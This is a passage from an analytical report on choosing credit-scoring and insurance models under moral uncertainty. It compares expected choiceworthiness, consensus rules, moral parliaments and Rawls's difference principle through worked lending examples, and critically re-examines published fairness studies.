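| Choice | 0.5 | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| Other people's choice | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unjust statistical facts | 0.7 | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Prioritarianism | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.2 | −30 | 0 | −10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −81 | 0 | 7 |

A3's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the credence beside it. The two violated principles contribute −25 and −35, and the three theories below them contribute 24, 45 and −2. The total is 7, so A3 ranks first.

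All the numbers in the first six rows are invented, though Loi and Christen explain most of the scores. A1 has the highest utilitarian score because it produces the most total benefit. Prioritarians support A1 only weakly because most of its customers are already well off. They prefer A3, which covers more people from the worst-off group. Egalitarians object to both A1 and A3 because the poorer sex pays more. Loi and Christen suggest that in practice experts could supply the scores, but they call the credences "purely subjective".

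The credences add up to 2.5, which is coherent if the principles are not all rivals. The three theories about consequences are rivals, and their credences add up to 1. The other principles can be read as further reasons, each of which may hold whichever of the three theories is correct.

### How easily the verdict changes

A3's lead over A1 is very secure. A1 scores higher only on utilitarianism, and A3 would still lead by 74 points even if the insurer raised its credence in utilitarianism to 1 and changed nothing else.

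A3's lead over A2 is fragile. A2 overtakes A3 if the insurer's credence in the unjust statistical facts principle rises from 0.7 to above 0.84, or if its credence in prioritarianism falls from 0.5 to below about 0.42. The second result assumes the other credences stay the same. If credence in egalitarianism rises as credence in prioritarianism falls, A2 takes the lead when the latter reaches about 0.43. If credence in utilitarianism rises instead, A3 stays ahead even when credence in prioritarianism reaches zero.

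The ranking also depends on the zeros in the second row, where Loi and Christen simply assume that none of the algorithms violates the other people's choice principle. But in their earlier example of an insurer that predicts life expectancy from sunscreen purchases, indirect discrimination violates all three principles. If A3 scored −50 on this principle here, its total would fall by 15 points to −8, and A2 would rank first.

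Finally, A2 wins if the scores on the two violated principles increase in size by about 12%, so that A3 scores −56 on each instead of −50. This small change to invented numbers decides whether people can buy the insurance at all.

### Comparing reasons across theories

Multiplying all the choice principle's scores by 1.12 does not change how the algorithms compare under that principle. A1 still violates it twice as badly as A3, and A2 still does not violate it. The change matters only when the insurer adds these scores to those of other theories, because unchosen disadvantages then count for more relative to, say, total well-being. The insurer therefore needs to know how strong one theory's reasons are compared with another's. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

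MacAskill and Ord defend their method only for cases where such comparisons are possible, and say that none of the existing accounts of how to make them seems completely plausible. Loi and Christen assume that approximate comparisons are possible and would ask experts to make them.

One of the three strategies for comparing moral theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) is to look for common ground. If two theories both value welfare and only one also values beauty, a unit of welfare can serve as the measure for both. This might work for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which both value well-being, but it helps much less in comparing either with the choice principle. Another strategy assumes that all moral theories share a single scale of choiceworthiness. But rival theories may not share one, and it is hard to see how anyone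 could find out whether they do.

The remaining strategy is to rescale the theories so that each theory's influence is proportional to its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the distance between the best and worst available options as equal under every theory. If the insurer stretches each theory's scores to a range of 100, A3 still beats A2, by about 7 points. But if it first discards A1, which has no chance of winning, and rescales the other two options' scores, A2 beats A3 by 60 points. It would be odd for the choice between A2 and A3 to depend on whether the insurer had already deleted A1. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoid this by equalizing the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options, not just the available ones. However, there are infinitely many possible options and no obvious neutral way to weight them.

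Theories with extreme stakes create another difficulty. If a director gives even 1% credence to the view that any approval gap is infinitely wrong, that view would outweigh all the others and the lender would have to use M4. MacAskill and Ord reply that tiny chances of infinite harm cause the same problem under factual uncertainty, and that the solution should be the same in both cases, though they think nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. They also suggest that some views with absolute prohibitions only rank options, without any measure of how much worse one is than another. These views would need a different method, such as a voting rule.

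### The lender's models

The lender can also use expected choiceworthiness. Suppose a director has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in giving priority to group B, and 0.25 in strict egalitarianism. As before, these views judge the models by total benefit, group B's benefit and the approval gap, respectively. The first two already share a unit, the benefit to a borrower of one repaid loan. The director still has to judge the number *k* of these units that would matter as much as one point of the approval gap matters if egalitarianism is correct.

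Moving from M1 to M2 lowers total benefit by 88, raises group B's own benefit by 44 and closes 15 points of the gap. Expected choiceworthiness therefore changes by

0.4 × (−88) + 0.35 × 44 + 0.25 × 15*k* = 3.75*k* − 19.8.

This is positive if *k* is above about 5.3. By the same calculation, M3 overtakes M2 when *k* passes 19, and M4 overtakes M3 when it passes 23. M5 never scores highest. The director does not need an exact value of *k*, because M2 scores highest anywhere between 5.3 and 19. This verdict is much more stable than the insurer's, at least for someone with these credences.

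Using this method, the lender can choose one model even though the three theories rank the models differently. Requiring all three theories to agree, as in the previous section, left the lender with four models.

### A rule that everyone could accept

Loi and Christen's second method does require agreement. It comes from Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral views support the same policy, each for their own reasons. Loi and Christen assume that all the insurer's customers see some objection to indirect discrimination, and that each is a convinced utilitarian, prioritarian or egalitarian. The insurer should replace A1 with another algorithm only if the new one

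- produces more total utility than A1,
- improves the conditions of the worst off in society,
- leads to less social inequality, and
- is commercially sustainable.

All the customers then have reason to prefer the new algorithm, even if none thinks it is the best one. Loi and Christen describe how a new algorithm might pass. If premiums fell a little for the group that pays most and rose a little for the other group, enough new customers might join from the first group to increase total utility. This would work only if enough low-risk customers accepted the higher price out of solidarity.

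A3 fails the first condition because its utilitarian score in the table is 80, below A1's 100. A2 also fails, since its utilitarian score is 0 and it is not sustainable. The insurer therefore keeps A1, which came last under the first method with a score of −81. Loi and Christen do not apply the consensus rule to their own table, so they do not discuss this conflict.

They do say that when no algorithm passes, the approach does not legitimize abandoning the accurate model. Which model the insurer starts with therefore matters a great deal morally. The rule requires agreement to abandon A1 but not to keep it, even though all the customers object to something in it. If the insurer already used A3 and needed agreement to abandon it, prioritarians and egalitarians would both object to A1, and A3 would stay.

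The same thing happens to the lender. If it starts with M1, every alternative has a lower total benefit, so it keeps M1. If it starts with M4, every alternative has a larger approval gap, so it keeps M4. It would also keep M2 or M3 if it started with either. If the rule is read strictly, the lender would even keep M5, because M2 only ties with it on the approval gap. Allowing ties would fix the problem with M5, but a larger problem would remain. Lenders with the same applicants, options and values could still end up with different models, depending on which one each happened to install first.

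Favouring the current model by default may sometimes be reasonable, for instance because customers have planned around existing prices. But the lender would need to justify that default, and the fact that people disagree does not justify it.

### Other responses to moral uncertainty

A simpler approach is to follow the theory one finds most credible and ignore the rest. The director would then follow utilitarianism and choose M1. However, the choice can depend on how finely one divides the theories. If the director distinguished two versions of utilitarianism that agree about lending but differ elsewhere, and gave each a credence of 0.2, priority to group B would become the most credible theory. The lender would then switch to M2. MacAskill and Ord give a more extreme example of someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and the other 98% split evenly among 98 slightly different versions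 of prioritarianism. This person would have to follow utilitarianism while being almost certain that it was mistaken. Johan Gustafsson defended the approach in 2014 but withdrew his support in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than some other available series according to every theory one takes seriously.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the problem of dividing theories. For the director, that is again M1, which has a 40% probability of being right. But this approach ignores how much is at stake under each theory, so a 51% chance of being slightly wrong would count as worse than a 49% chance of committing an atrocity.

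The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested a moral parliament, a kind of metaphor that he said "seems to get things roughly right". Each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and they bargain before voting. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) suggests that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates believe that even a small minority might get its way, they have a reason to look for compromises.

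The director's parliament would have 40 utilitarians, 35 delegates for group B and 25 egalitarians. If each voted for their favourite, the lottery would offer a 40% chance of M1, 35% of M2 and 25% of M4, with an expected total benefit of 636 and an expected approval gap of 17.6 points. M2 has a higher total benefit (648) and a smaller gap (15.5 points), and it is the first choice of group B's delegates. All the delegates would therefore prefer an agreement on M2 to the lottery. The director would not have to choose a value for *k*, because each group of delegates compares the options only on its own scale.

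The delegates won't always find such a convenient compromise, and different bargaining rules can lead to different results. Newberry and Ord also point out that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting it settle many decisions together reduces this problem but makes the bargaining too complicated to work out.

Some philosophers deny that scoring across theories is necessary. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that what people should do usually depends on the moral truth and on their beliefs about non-moral facts, not on their confidence in moral theories. Harman's example is a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the supposed wrong is serious enough, breaking his promise would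 have the higher expected moral value. Harman thinks he should teach her anyway, and that she could rightly resent him if he refused, because holding a false moral view does not excuse treating someone badly.

Weatherson (2014) reaches a similar conclusion in *Running Risks Morally* by comparing two kinds of caution. A baker who is unsure whether a bottle contains syrup or arsenic should leave it out of the cake. But someone who has studied the arguments and rightly concluded that eating meat is permissible does nothing wrong by ordering steak, even if they still have some doubt. Weatherson thinks that people who avoid meat only because it might be wrong care about rightness in the abstract rather than about what makes acts right or wrong.

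On this view, the lender's developer should take account of uncertainty about who will default and how badly a default hurts a borrower, but not about whether equality matters in itself. The developer should give equality due weight if it does matter in itself and ignore it otherwise. That may be correct, but it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know whether equality matters. Harman's argument is still a useful warning about subjective credences. If an insurer is certain of utilitarianism, the weighted sum selects A1. If A1 treats women unjustly, having done the sum correctly does not excuse the insurer.

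These responses lead to different models, so a director could also reasonably be uncertain about which response to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project. Others reply that taking account of some of one's doubts is better than ignoring them all, or that the competing methods eventually agree under certain assumptions.

### Whether the weights are harder than the choice

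Buijsman objects that nothing settles the scores and weights. Buijsman also argues that choosing between general moral principles may be harder than making the original decision, for example about whether false positives matter more than false negatives in a particular use. A loan officer may have a well-informed opinion on whether closing 11 points of the approval gap is worth 60 more mistakes, but no idea how likely prioritarianism is to be true.

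*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training AI systems, suggests instead asking experts what they would do in a range of specific situations and inferring a common scale from their answers. The lender's directors might find it easier to say whether they would give up ten repaid loans to narrow the gap by one point than to estimate *k* in the abstract. This helps only if some cases are clearer than the one the lender faces.

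The weights can also depend on the situation. *Accounting for Context* (2026) does this for a hypothetical agent, FROBO, which must choose between two rooms. Its credence in utilitarianism is 0.2 when it assesses the left room and 0.6 when it assesses the right one. The right room scores 1.2 and the left 0.2, and the right room would also win if FROBO used either set of credences for both. In closer cases, though, an option could win only because its weights were more favourable. A lender that adjusted its credences should therefore at least use the same ones for all its models.

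The best reply to Buijsman is that explicit weights can be inspected and varied. A lender that picks M2 by intuition has also decided how much equality matters compared with total benefit, but nobody can see what it decided or test whether a different view would have changed the result. With explicit weights, the directors can find out which of their disagreements affect the choice. Two directors who set *k* at 7 and 15 don't need to agree on a value if they share the credences in the example, since both would choose M2. The insurer, by contrast, would learn that its verdict depends on differences too small for anyone to judge reliably.

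This reply does not show that any particular weights are correct, and people can still adjust the weights until they get the answer they want, but they have to do so openly. Suppose *k* is 10 and a director wants M1 because it earns the most. If the other two views keep their relative weights, the director would have to claim a credence of just over 0.5 in utilitarianism, instead of 0.4. Colleagues could then ask whether the director is equally confident in utilitarianism when it would cost the lender money.

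## Deciding by a single theory of justice

Buijsman avoids weighing moral theories against one another by using only one, Rawls's theory of justice. He chooses it because it is one of the most influential accounts of how a society should distribute benefits and harms, and he draws two rules for developers from it.

### Two rules for developers

Rawls's first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties. His second allows social and economic inequalities if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle.

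Buijsman's first rule covers decisions about who gets access to offices and positions, such as hiring and admission to education. Rawls thought that people's social and economic background should not affect their chances in such competitions. The most direct test would be to check whether an applicant's background affected the result, but developers rarely have a causal model that captures such situations, and a wrong model produces mistakes that are hard to spot. Buijsman therefore uses parity instead, usually conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as their qualifications. If talent is spread equally across groups, equal opportunities should lead to equal rates. He still wants developers to estimate how parity affects people's welfare, because the goal is real opportunity rather than equal rates.

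Under the second rule, which covers everything else, the developer should choose the model that leaves the worst-off people as well off as possible in absolute terms. The gap between groups does not matter in itself, so a model that widens it is still preferable if the worst-off people gain.

Which rule applies can affect the choice of model. Buijsman puts loans under the second rule, but a loan can also pay for a degree or start a business, and he leaves it partly to organisations to decide which decisions are fundamental to people's access to society. A lender that considered its student loans fundamental would start from parity, which favours M4. Under the second rule, the choice depends on how the loans affect the people who get them.

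### Loans and cancer diagnoses

Buijsman argues that false positives matter most in lending, because a default damages both the borrower's finances and the bank's profits, so a developer should look at false positive rates first. To decide how much accuracy to give up, the developer should add up the effects of good and bad loans on the disadvantaged group, and accept the less accurate model if the group benefits overall. His only limit is that the bank must be able to stay in business. He objects to Lee, Floridi and Singh's indicators because the total value of loans and the approval rate of black applicants could both rise while borrowers fall into debt.

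Equalizing false positive rates may not help the worst off, however. By the earlier estimate, a lender that started from M1 and matched group A's false positive rate would approve 60 more defaulters in group B and about 52 more people who repay. If a default does more than about seven-eighths as much harm as a repaid loan does good, these extra loans leave group B worse off. A lender that can estimate welfare directly can ignore the fairness measure. The measure is more useful as a hint about where to look for harm, which is roughly how Buijsman introduces it. He notes that a lender could minimize false positives by hardly lending to anyone.

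His other case is a program that helps diagnose lung cancer. A false alarm could lead to unnecessary chemotherapy, although doctors would normally confirm the diagnosis first. If the program misses a cancer, the patient may go through many more rounds of tests before anyone finds it. Buijsman expects missed cancers to do more harm, as long as the program is not the final check before treatment, so he would try to equalize the rate of missed cancers across groups. He calls this speculation and would rather have data on the health effects.

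Buijsman would accept somewhat fewer correct diagnoses overall if the worst-off patients got better care as a result. He would reject a program that was 99% accurate for the well-off and no better than chance for the worst off, even if it got more diagnoses right in total. The worst off could mean the sickest patients or the poorest. Buijsman sees some merit in both readings but chooses the people who are worst off in society generally, because Rawls's principle is about a just society rather than a just clinic. Treating the sickest first may still be the best policy for the poor. He also admits that health may be so basic to people's prospects that it belongs under the first rule.

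### What the mortgage study measured

For evidence on loans, Buijsman cites *AI and Housing Discrimination* (2022), in which Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019 to predict whether lenders had approved them. They then used Fairlearn to train a second model that approved black applicants and everyone else at similar rates, and compared the two models on 572,326 applications, 44,018 of them from black applicants.

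| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Approval rate, black applicants | 10.7% | 28.4% |
| Approval rate, other applicants | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average approved loan, black applicants | $258,250 | $163,820 |
| Average approved loan, other applicants | $310,750 | $288,190 |
| Approved applicants whom lenders had refused | 4,551 | 21,039 |

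Buijsman writes that lending to black applicants rose by $1,273 million, which "easily" made up for a fall of $740 million for everyone else. The $1,273 million is the 7,772 additional approvals multiplied by the new average loan, but this ignores the fall in the average loan. Multiplying each model's number of loans by its average loan gives a rise of about $827 million, from $1.22 billion to $2.05 billion. This still exceeds the fall for other applicants, but only by about $88 million on total lending of $47 billion.

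The models only approve or refuse an application for a given sum, so the average must have fallen because the second model approved more of the smaller applications, not because anyone's loan shrank. Buijsman rightly gives the lower average little weight, although he accepts the study's claim that individual applicants were worse off.

The term "false positive" causes a more serious problem. Zou and Khern-am-nuai use it for applicants whom the model approved but lenders had refused, and the number of these rose by 362%. Buijsman treats them as people who would end up in debt, and guesses that they could be more than half of the black applicants approved. That proportion is about right, since the published accuracy figures imply 57%. But Zou and Khern-am-nuai had no data on repayment, and they leave it to future research to find out which borrowers default.

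A refusal is a poor stand-in for a default, as in Lee and Floridi's mortgage work. If a default costs a lender six times what a good loan earns, the lender will refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below 86%, many of whom would have repaid. Zou and Khern-am-nuai also found that past lenders were less likely to approve black applicants than similar applicants of other races. Some of the 57% were probably good borrowers whom lenders should have approved. The data therefore don't establish the study's conclusion that the fairer model left black applicants, white applicants and lenders all worse off, or Buijsman's more cautious suggestion that black applicants probably lost on balance. His rule depends on how many of the additional borrowers would repay, which nobody measured.

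### How equal approval rates can harm borrowers

Buijsman's suspicion that wider lending can backfire comes from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). Until then, most fairness researchers had studied a single round of decisions, without asking how those decisions change the people they affect.

In the model that Liu and colleagues proposed, each applicant has a credit score, and a higher score means a higher chance of repaying. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default, while applicants whom the bank refuses keep the score they had. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is *ρ*, the expected change is

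*ρ* × (gain from repaying) − (1 − *ρ*) × (loss from defaulting).

If repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, as in the simulations, a loan raises the expected score only of people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

If the bank approves people in order from the highest score to the lowest, the group's average score rises, peaks and then falls as the bank lends to more people. The average can end up lower than if the bank had lent to nobody, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. They use the term relative harm when the group does worse than it would if the bank maximized its profit.

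In this model, a profit-maximizing bank does no active harm if a default hurts the bank more than the borrower, relative to what each gains from a repaid loan. The bank then stops lending before its loans start to hurt borrowers on average. Demographic parity can make it lend past that point, particularly if the disadvantaged group is small. The bank can equalize approval rates by lending less to the majority or more to the minority, and changing decisions about a small minority costs it less. Equal opportunity can cause the same harm. Either constraint can also help the group, and Liu and colleagues found some settings where demographic parity did better and others where equal opportunity did. If a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends the group too little to begin with, so a fairness constraint has more room to help.

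With the same gain and loss, the average score in group B would rise by 19.5 points under M1, 12.8 under M2, 5.3 under M3 and 1.9 under M4. None of the models causes active harm, but the rise under M4 is less than a tenth of the rise under M1. It would disappear if the lender approved about 50 more people than under M4, with the same mix of repayers and defaulters as in the step from M3 to M4.

Liu and colleagues compared only profit maximization, demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their results are therefore a good reason to distrust demographic parity in lending, but they are no evidence for Buijsman's claim that predictive equality would prevent the harm. Liu and colleagues also describe a policy where the bank maximizes the disadvantaged group's average score without giving up more than a set amount of profit. This policy is much closer to Buijsman's second rule.

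Later researchers have changed the model's assumptions, sometimes with very different results. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, also simulated lending with American credit scores, but assumed that a refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. Their lender breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. They gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's objective, found the best policy for each weight, and applied the policy again after the scores had changed. When fairness meant lowering the refusal rate of the group refused more often, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a policy with a higher weight that was at least as good for both the lender and the group, and better for one of them. At a weight of about 0.19, the cut-off for black applicants dropped from about 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for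 white applicants did not change.

The lender benefits because it loses almost nothing by approving people just below its break-even point. Those who repay return with higher scores and become profitable customers, and the lender can refuse to lend again to those who default. The advantage vanished when fairness meant equal refusal rates, because the lender then also turned away more white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. Valdrighi and colleagues call the version of fairness that benefits the lender "Rawlsian", but it counts every refusal as an equal loss and ignores the harm of a default, which concerns Buijsman most.

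They also found that accuracy can improve for a bad reason. In a simulation where credit scores could only fall, and only after a default, approving more black applicants made them less creditworthy. The lender's later decisions became more accurate because it now correctly refused more of them.

Both papers use assumed changes in credit scores, not measured ones. They also equate a person's welfare with their credit score, a point *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) makes about the 2018 model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that needs no assumed formula and learns from any recorded outcome, such as borrowers' savings rates. But the lender would have to wait years for those records, and the method assumes that conditions stay the same in the meantime.

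### The lender's choice under the difference principle

Take group B as the worst off, and let a repaid loan be worth 1 to a borrower and a default cost *c*, both compared with being refused. Group B's total benefit is then 800 − 140*c* under M1, 940 − 300*c* under M2, 1,020 − 440*c* under M3 and 1,050 − 500*c* under M4. By the earlier calculation, moving from M1 to M2 helps group B only if *c* is below seven-eighths, or 0.875, and moving from M3 to M4 only if it is below 0.5. For the step between them, from M2 to M3, the limit is 80/140, or 0.571. Together these give the full rule:

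| Harm of a default (*c*) | Best model for group B |
|---|---|
| Above 0.875 | M1 |
| Between 0.571 and 0.875 | M2 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.571 | M3 |
| Below 0.5 | M4 |

A lender that accepts Rawls's theory without reservation could therefore still choose any of the four models. It lacks an estimate of how much a default hurts a borrower compared with how much a repaid loan helps. A rough estimate is enough if *c* is 1 or more, because the lender will then choose M1. But if *c* is between 0.5 and 0.6, small differences in its value decide which of three models the lender chooses.

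Published assumptions about *c* vary too much to settle the matter. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses an illustrative lending example that assigns the borrower a value of 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, and a small loss for being denied a loan they would have repaid. The next table converts these figures and those from the two credit-score models into values of *c*.

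| Assumptions | Repaid loan | Default | Refusal | *c* | Best model for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +75 | −150 | 0 | 2 | M1 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | +75 | −150 | −50 | 0.8 | M2 |
| Hertweck and colleagues | +10 | −5 | −1 for those who would have repaid, otherwise 0 | 0.45 | M4 |

The first two rows differ only in what happens to people the lender refuses. If a refused applicant loses 50 points, repaying a loan leaves a borrower 125 points better off than being refused, and defaulting leaves them 100 points worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried gains of 37.5 and 150 points for a repaid loan. With a gain of 37.5 points, M1 would be the best choice for group B, and with 150 points, M3 and M4 would tie.

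It is hard to say which assumption about refusals is more realistic. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower a credit score in reality, but only slightly compared with a default. But *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) points out that a historically disadvantaged population may find it harder to re-establish its credit without access to loans. This harm may not show up in a credit score for years.

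Buijsman accepts that no measure of welfare works for every use of an algorithm, and that choosing one involves values. Until there is a better measure, he suggests looking at the goods the algorithm distributes, such as loans or health. This works reasonably well for health. In lending, a developer who took the suggestion literally would count only loans, which means setting *c* at zero, and would choose M4 without counting the defaults. The lender needs some figure for what borrowers lose when they default.

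### Other ways to put Rawls into a model

Hertweck and colleagues ask the people involved six questions instead of committing to Rawls. The questions are what the decision maker gains, what the people affected gain, which groups to compare, who within those groups has an equal claim, what pattern of distribution is just, and how much the decision maker should give up to achieve it. For the pattern, users can choose equality, the greatest benefit to the worst-off group, extra weight for worse-off groups, or a minimum for everyone.

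For this report's lender, the choice between the first three patterns makes no difference. Group A's results are the same under M1 to M4, and group A is better off than group B under each of them. The model that is best for group B therefore also comes closest to equal welfare and gives the best result when the worse off receive extra weight. This assumes that equality means equal welfare, not equal approval rates.

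Who has a claim matters much more. In an example using German credit data, Hertweck and colleagues suppose that only people who would repay have a claim to benefit from the bank's decisions. They then choose Rawls's pattern and try to raise the average benefit of these women or men, whichever is lower. The calculation excludes defaulters, so the harm of a default no longer counts. For the lender in the running example, this would favour M4 whatever the value of *c*, because M4 approves the most repayers. Buijsman applies the same pattern to everyone in the group and could easily arrive at M1.

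Hertweck and colleagues tested about 40,000 pairs of cut-off rules for men and women. Most of the pairs on the frontier would have lost the bank money. A few of the profitable pairs combined a high fairness score with good profits, and the researchers imagine that the bank and its customers might settle on one of these. But the researchers say they have "no principled solution" for the last of the six questions, and that the answer instead reflects how strongly the people consulted care about fairness and profit.

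Buijsman puts the worst off first and counts the lender's profits only if the lender might go out of business. This rule is definite but very demanding. If *c* is 0.87, moving from M1 to M2 benefits group B by less than the value of one repaid loan, spread over 2,000 applicants. With the 6-to-1 costs used earlier, the lender's earnings would fall by 24%. The difference principle still requires the move, unless the lost earnings would eventually hurt group B too.

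Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a way to soften the principle. A utilitarian designer minimizes the average loss that a model's errors cause, and a Rawlsian designer minimizes the largest loss that any individual suffers. Rigobon's objective covers both and everything in between. If person *i* suffers a loss of ℓᵢ, the developer minimizes

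(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λℓᵢ)).

When λ is near zero, this is close to the average loss, and as λ grows it approaches the largest loss. For two people with losses of 0 and 1, it is 0.62 when λ is 1 and 0.93 when λ is 10.

In tests on five datasets, moving towards the Rawlsian end visibly lowered the largest loss but raised the average in two of them, including the COMPAS data. In the data on Taiwanese credit card customers, changing λ made almost no difference. More complex models sometimes reduced the largest loss without raising the average. In the COMPAS data, putting more weight on the worst individual loss also made the average losses of racial groups more equal, but by raising them, which is not what Rawls intended.

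The objective tells the developer how to reach each compromise, but not which λ to choose. Rigobon leaves that to the designer's preferences.

Rigobon also observes that a rule about the worst-off group is only partly Rawlsian. It puts the worst-off group first, but within the group it adds up gains and losses as a utilitarian would. In the calculation for group B, 940 repaid loans can outweigh 300 defaults even though different people gain and lose. A rule about the worst-off individual would not help the lender choose a model, because if default is the worst outcome, every model produces some defaults, and the lender could avoid them only by approving nobody.

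### Whether Rawls's principles apply to a lender

Rawls wrote about the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions and how they work together. He did not propose that every company should maximize the welfare of the worst off in each decision. Buijsman replies that companies are part of society and do much to shape it. He argues that a society could not live up to Rawls's principles if only governments followed them. He accepts that a company may have practical reasons for falling short of the principles, and doesn't expect a bank to fix unequal access to education.

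The reply makes it plausible that a lender has some duty towards the worst off, but it doesn't establish that choosing a model is the right way to fulfil it. We assumed earlier that a default harms the borrower by 0.6, and that the lender gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. On these assumptions, moving from M1 to M2 benefits group B by 44 and costs the lender 132. If the lender kept M1 and spent 60 on refunds or lower interest for borrowers in group B, both sides would do better than under M2. A government could achieve something similar with taxes and benefits. Someone who applied the difference principle to all of society's institutions together would look for such arrangements first. But a developer can usually choose only among models, and if nobody else is going to help group B, M2 may be the best option left.

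Rawls also ranked the difference principle last, after basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rigobon's paper assumes that both are already in place, but acknowledges that they may not be. If group B repays less often because employers discriminate against its members, a Rawlsian would object first to the employers. The lender can't fix that discrimination by choosing a model, though it could reasonably treat it as a reason to take more care over group B.

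### Who the worst off are

Group B is worse off on average, but some of its members are well off and some members of group A are poor. Buijsman concedes that black mortgage applicants are not exactly the worst off in American society. He recommends that developers also monitor people of low socioeconomic status, whom fairness research has often overlooked because it grew out of concerns about discrimination. Rawls's own category, the least advantaged in all of society, may be too broad to reveal which groups a particular system harms.

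This is good advice, but it can change the answer. The lender's table has no data on income. One variant of M3 closes the approval gap by rejecting the 360 weakest approved applicants in group A. If those applicants were mostly poor, a lender that defined the worst off by group would not count their loss, while one that used income might reject the variant for that reason. The poorest people may never apply for a loan, in which case none of the models affects them directly.

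Buijsman admits that developers will often be unsure about a model's effects and will sometimes choose wrongly. He still thinks the difference principle is worth using because it identifies what to estimate. A lender that has guessed *c* too low can discover the mistake by following up its borrowers, and then change its model. A promise to "balance" fairness and accuracy includes no estimate that the lender could check in this way.

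### Justifying the theory to people who reject it

The lender's customers and shareholders did not agree to live by Rawls's theory. Some may think, with the philosopher Robert Nozick, that a distribution is just if people legitimately acquired what they have, regardless of the result. Hertweck and colleagues exclude that view from their framework because it fits none of their patterns. A customer who holds it could fairly ask why the lender should give up any earnings for group B. Loi and Christen's consensus rule, which also goes back to Rawls, is at least meant to give such people a reason based on their own views.

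Buijsman presents his rules as a first step and does not claim that Rawls's theory should settle the question. He hopes that others will work out the implications of rival theories in the same detail. He expects this to clarify where the theories differ and to allow more nuanced decisions.

The comparison with utilitarianism suggests that he is at least partly right. A utilitarian adds the lender's gains and losses to group B's. If the lender's gains and losses are the same as before, the total is highest under M1 whenever *c* is above 0.05. A follower of Rawls chooses M1 only if *c* is above 0.875. The two disagree over most of the range between these values. But if Liu and colleagues are right that a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good, both will choose M1. In that case, the lender would do better to study what happens to its borrowers than to settle which theory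 is correct. It would still have to answer anyone who thinks that approval rates should be equal for their own sake, since they differ by 30.5 points under M1.

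## Fixing how much accuracy to give up for fairness

People who think that equal approval rates matter in themselves still have to decide how many mistaken decisions they would accept to bring the rates closer together. The most direct way to decide is to name an exchange rate. The lender gives each model the score

accuracy − *w* × approval gap,

with both measures in percentage points, and uses the model with the highest score. The weight *w* is the accuracy the lender would give up to close one point of the gap. With 10,000 applicants, one point of accuracy is 100 decisions, so setting *w* at 0.01 means accepting one more mistake for every point closed.

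The lender should move to the next model whenever *w* exceeds the accuracy lost per point of the gap closed. The earlier figures for those losses are therefore the thresholds for *w*.

| *w* | Mistakes accepted per point closed | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.013 | Fewer than 1.3 | M1 |
| 0.013 to 0.055 | 1.3 to 5.5 | M2 |
| 0.055 to 0.067 | 5.5 to 6.7 | M3 |
| Above 0.067 | More than 6.7 | M4 |

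The lender can also read the table from right to left, to see what value a choice of model implies for a point of the gap. If it uses M1 because that is what the software produced, it acts as if a point were worth less than 1.3 mistakes, even if nobody there has thought about it. If it uses M3, it acts as if a point were worth between 5.5 and 6.7 mistakes. Few people have such precise views, so a director who favours M3 probably has another reason, such as a limit of 5 points on the gap.

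Limits and rates can select different models. Suppose the developer finds a sixth model that has a gap of 10 points and makes 34 more mistakes than M2 and 26 fewer than M3. No other model dominates it, and a lender with a 10-point limit would choose it. But a lender that uses a rate would prefer the sixth model to M2 only if it accepts at least 6.2 more mistakes for each point cut from the gap. It would prefer the sixth model to M3 only if it accepts no more than 4.7, so no single rate selects the sixth model over both. The lender could still have a good reason to want this model if it thinks large gaps are disproportionately bad. If it counts the square of the gap instead of the gap itself, some weights select the sixth model.

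### Kinney's argument for a weighted sum

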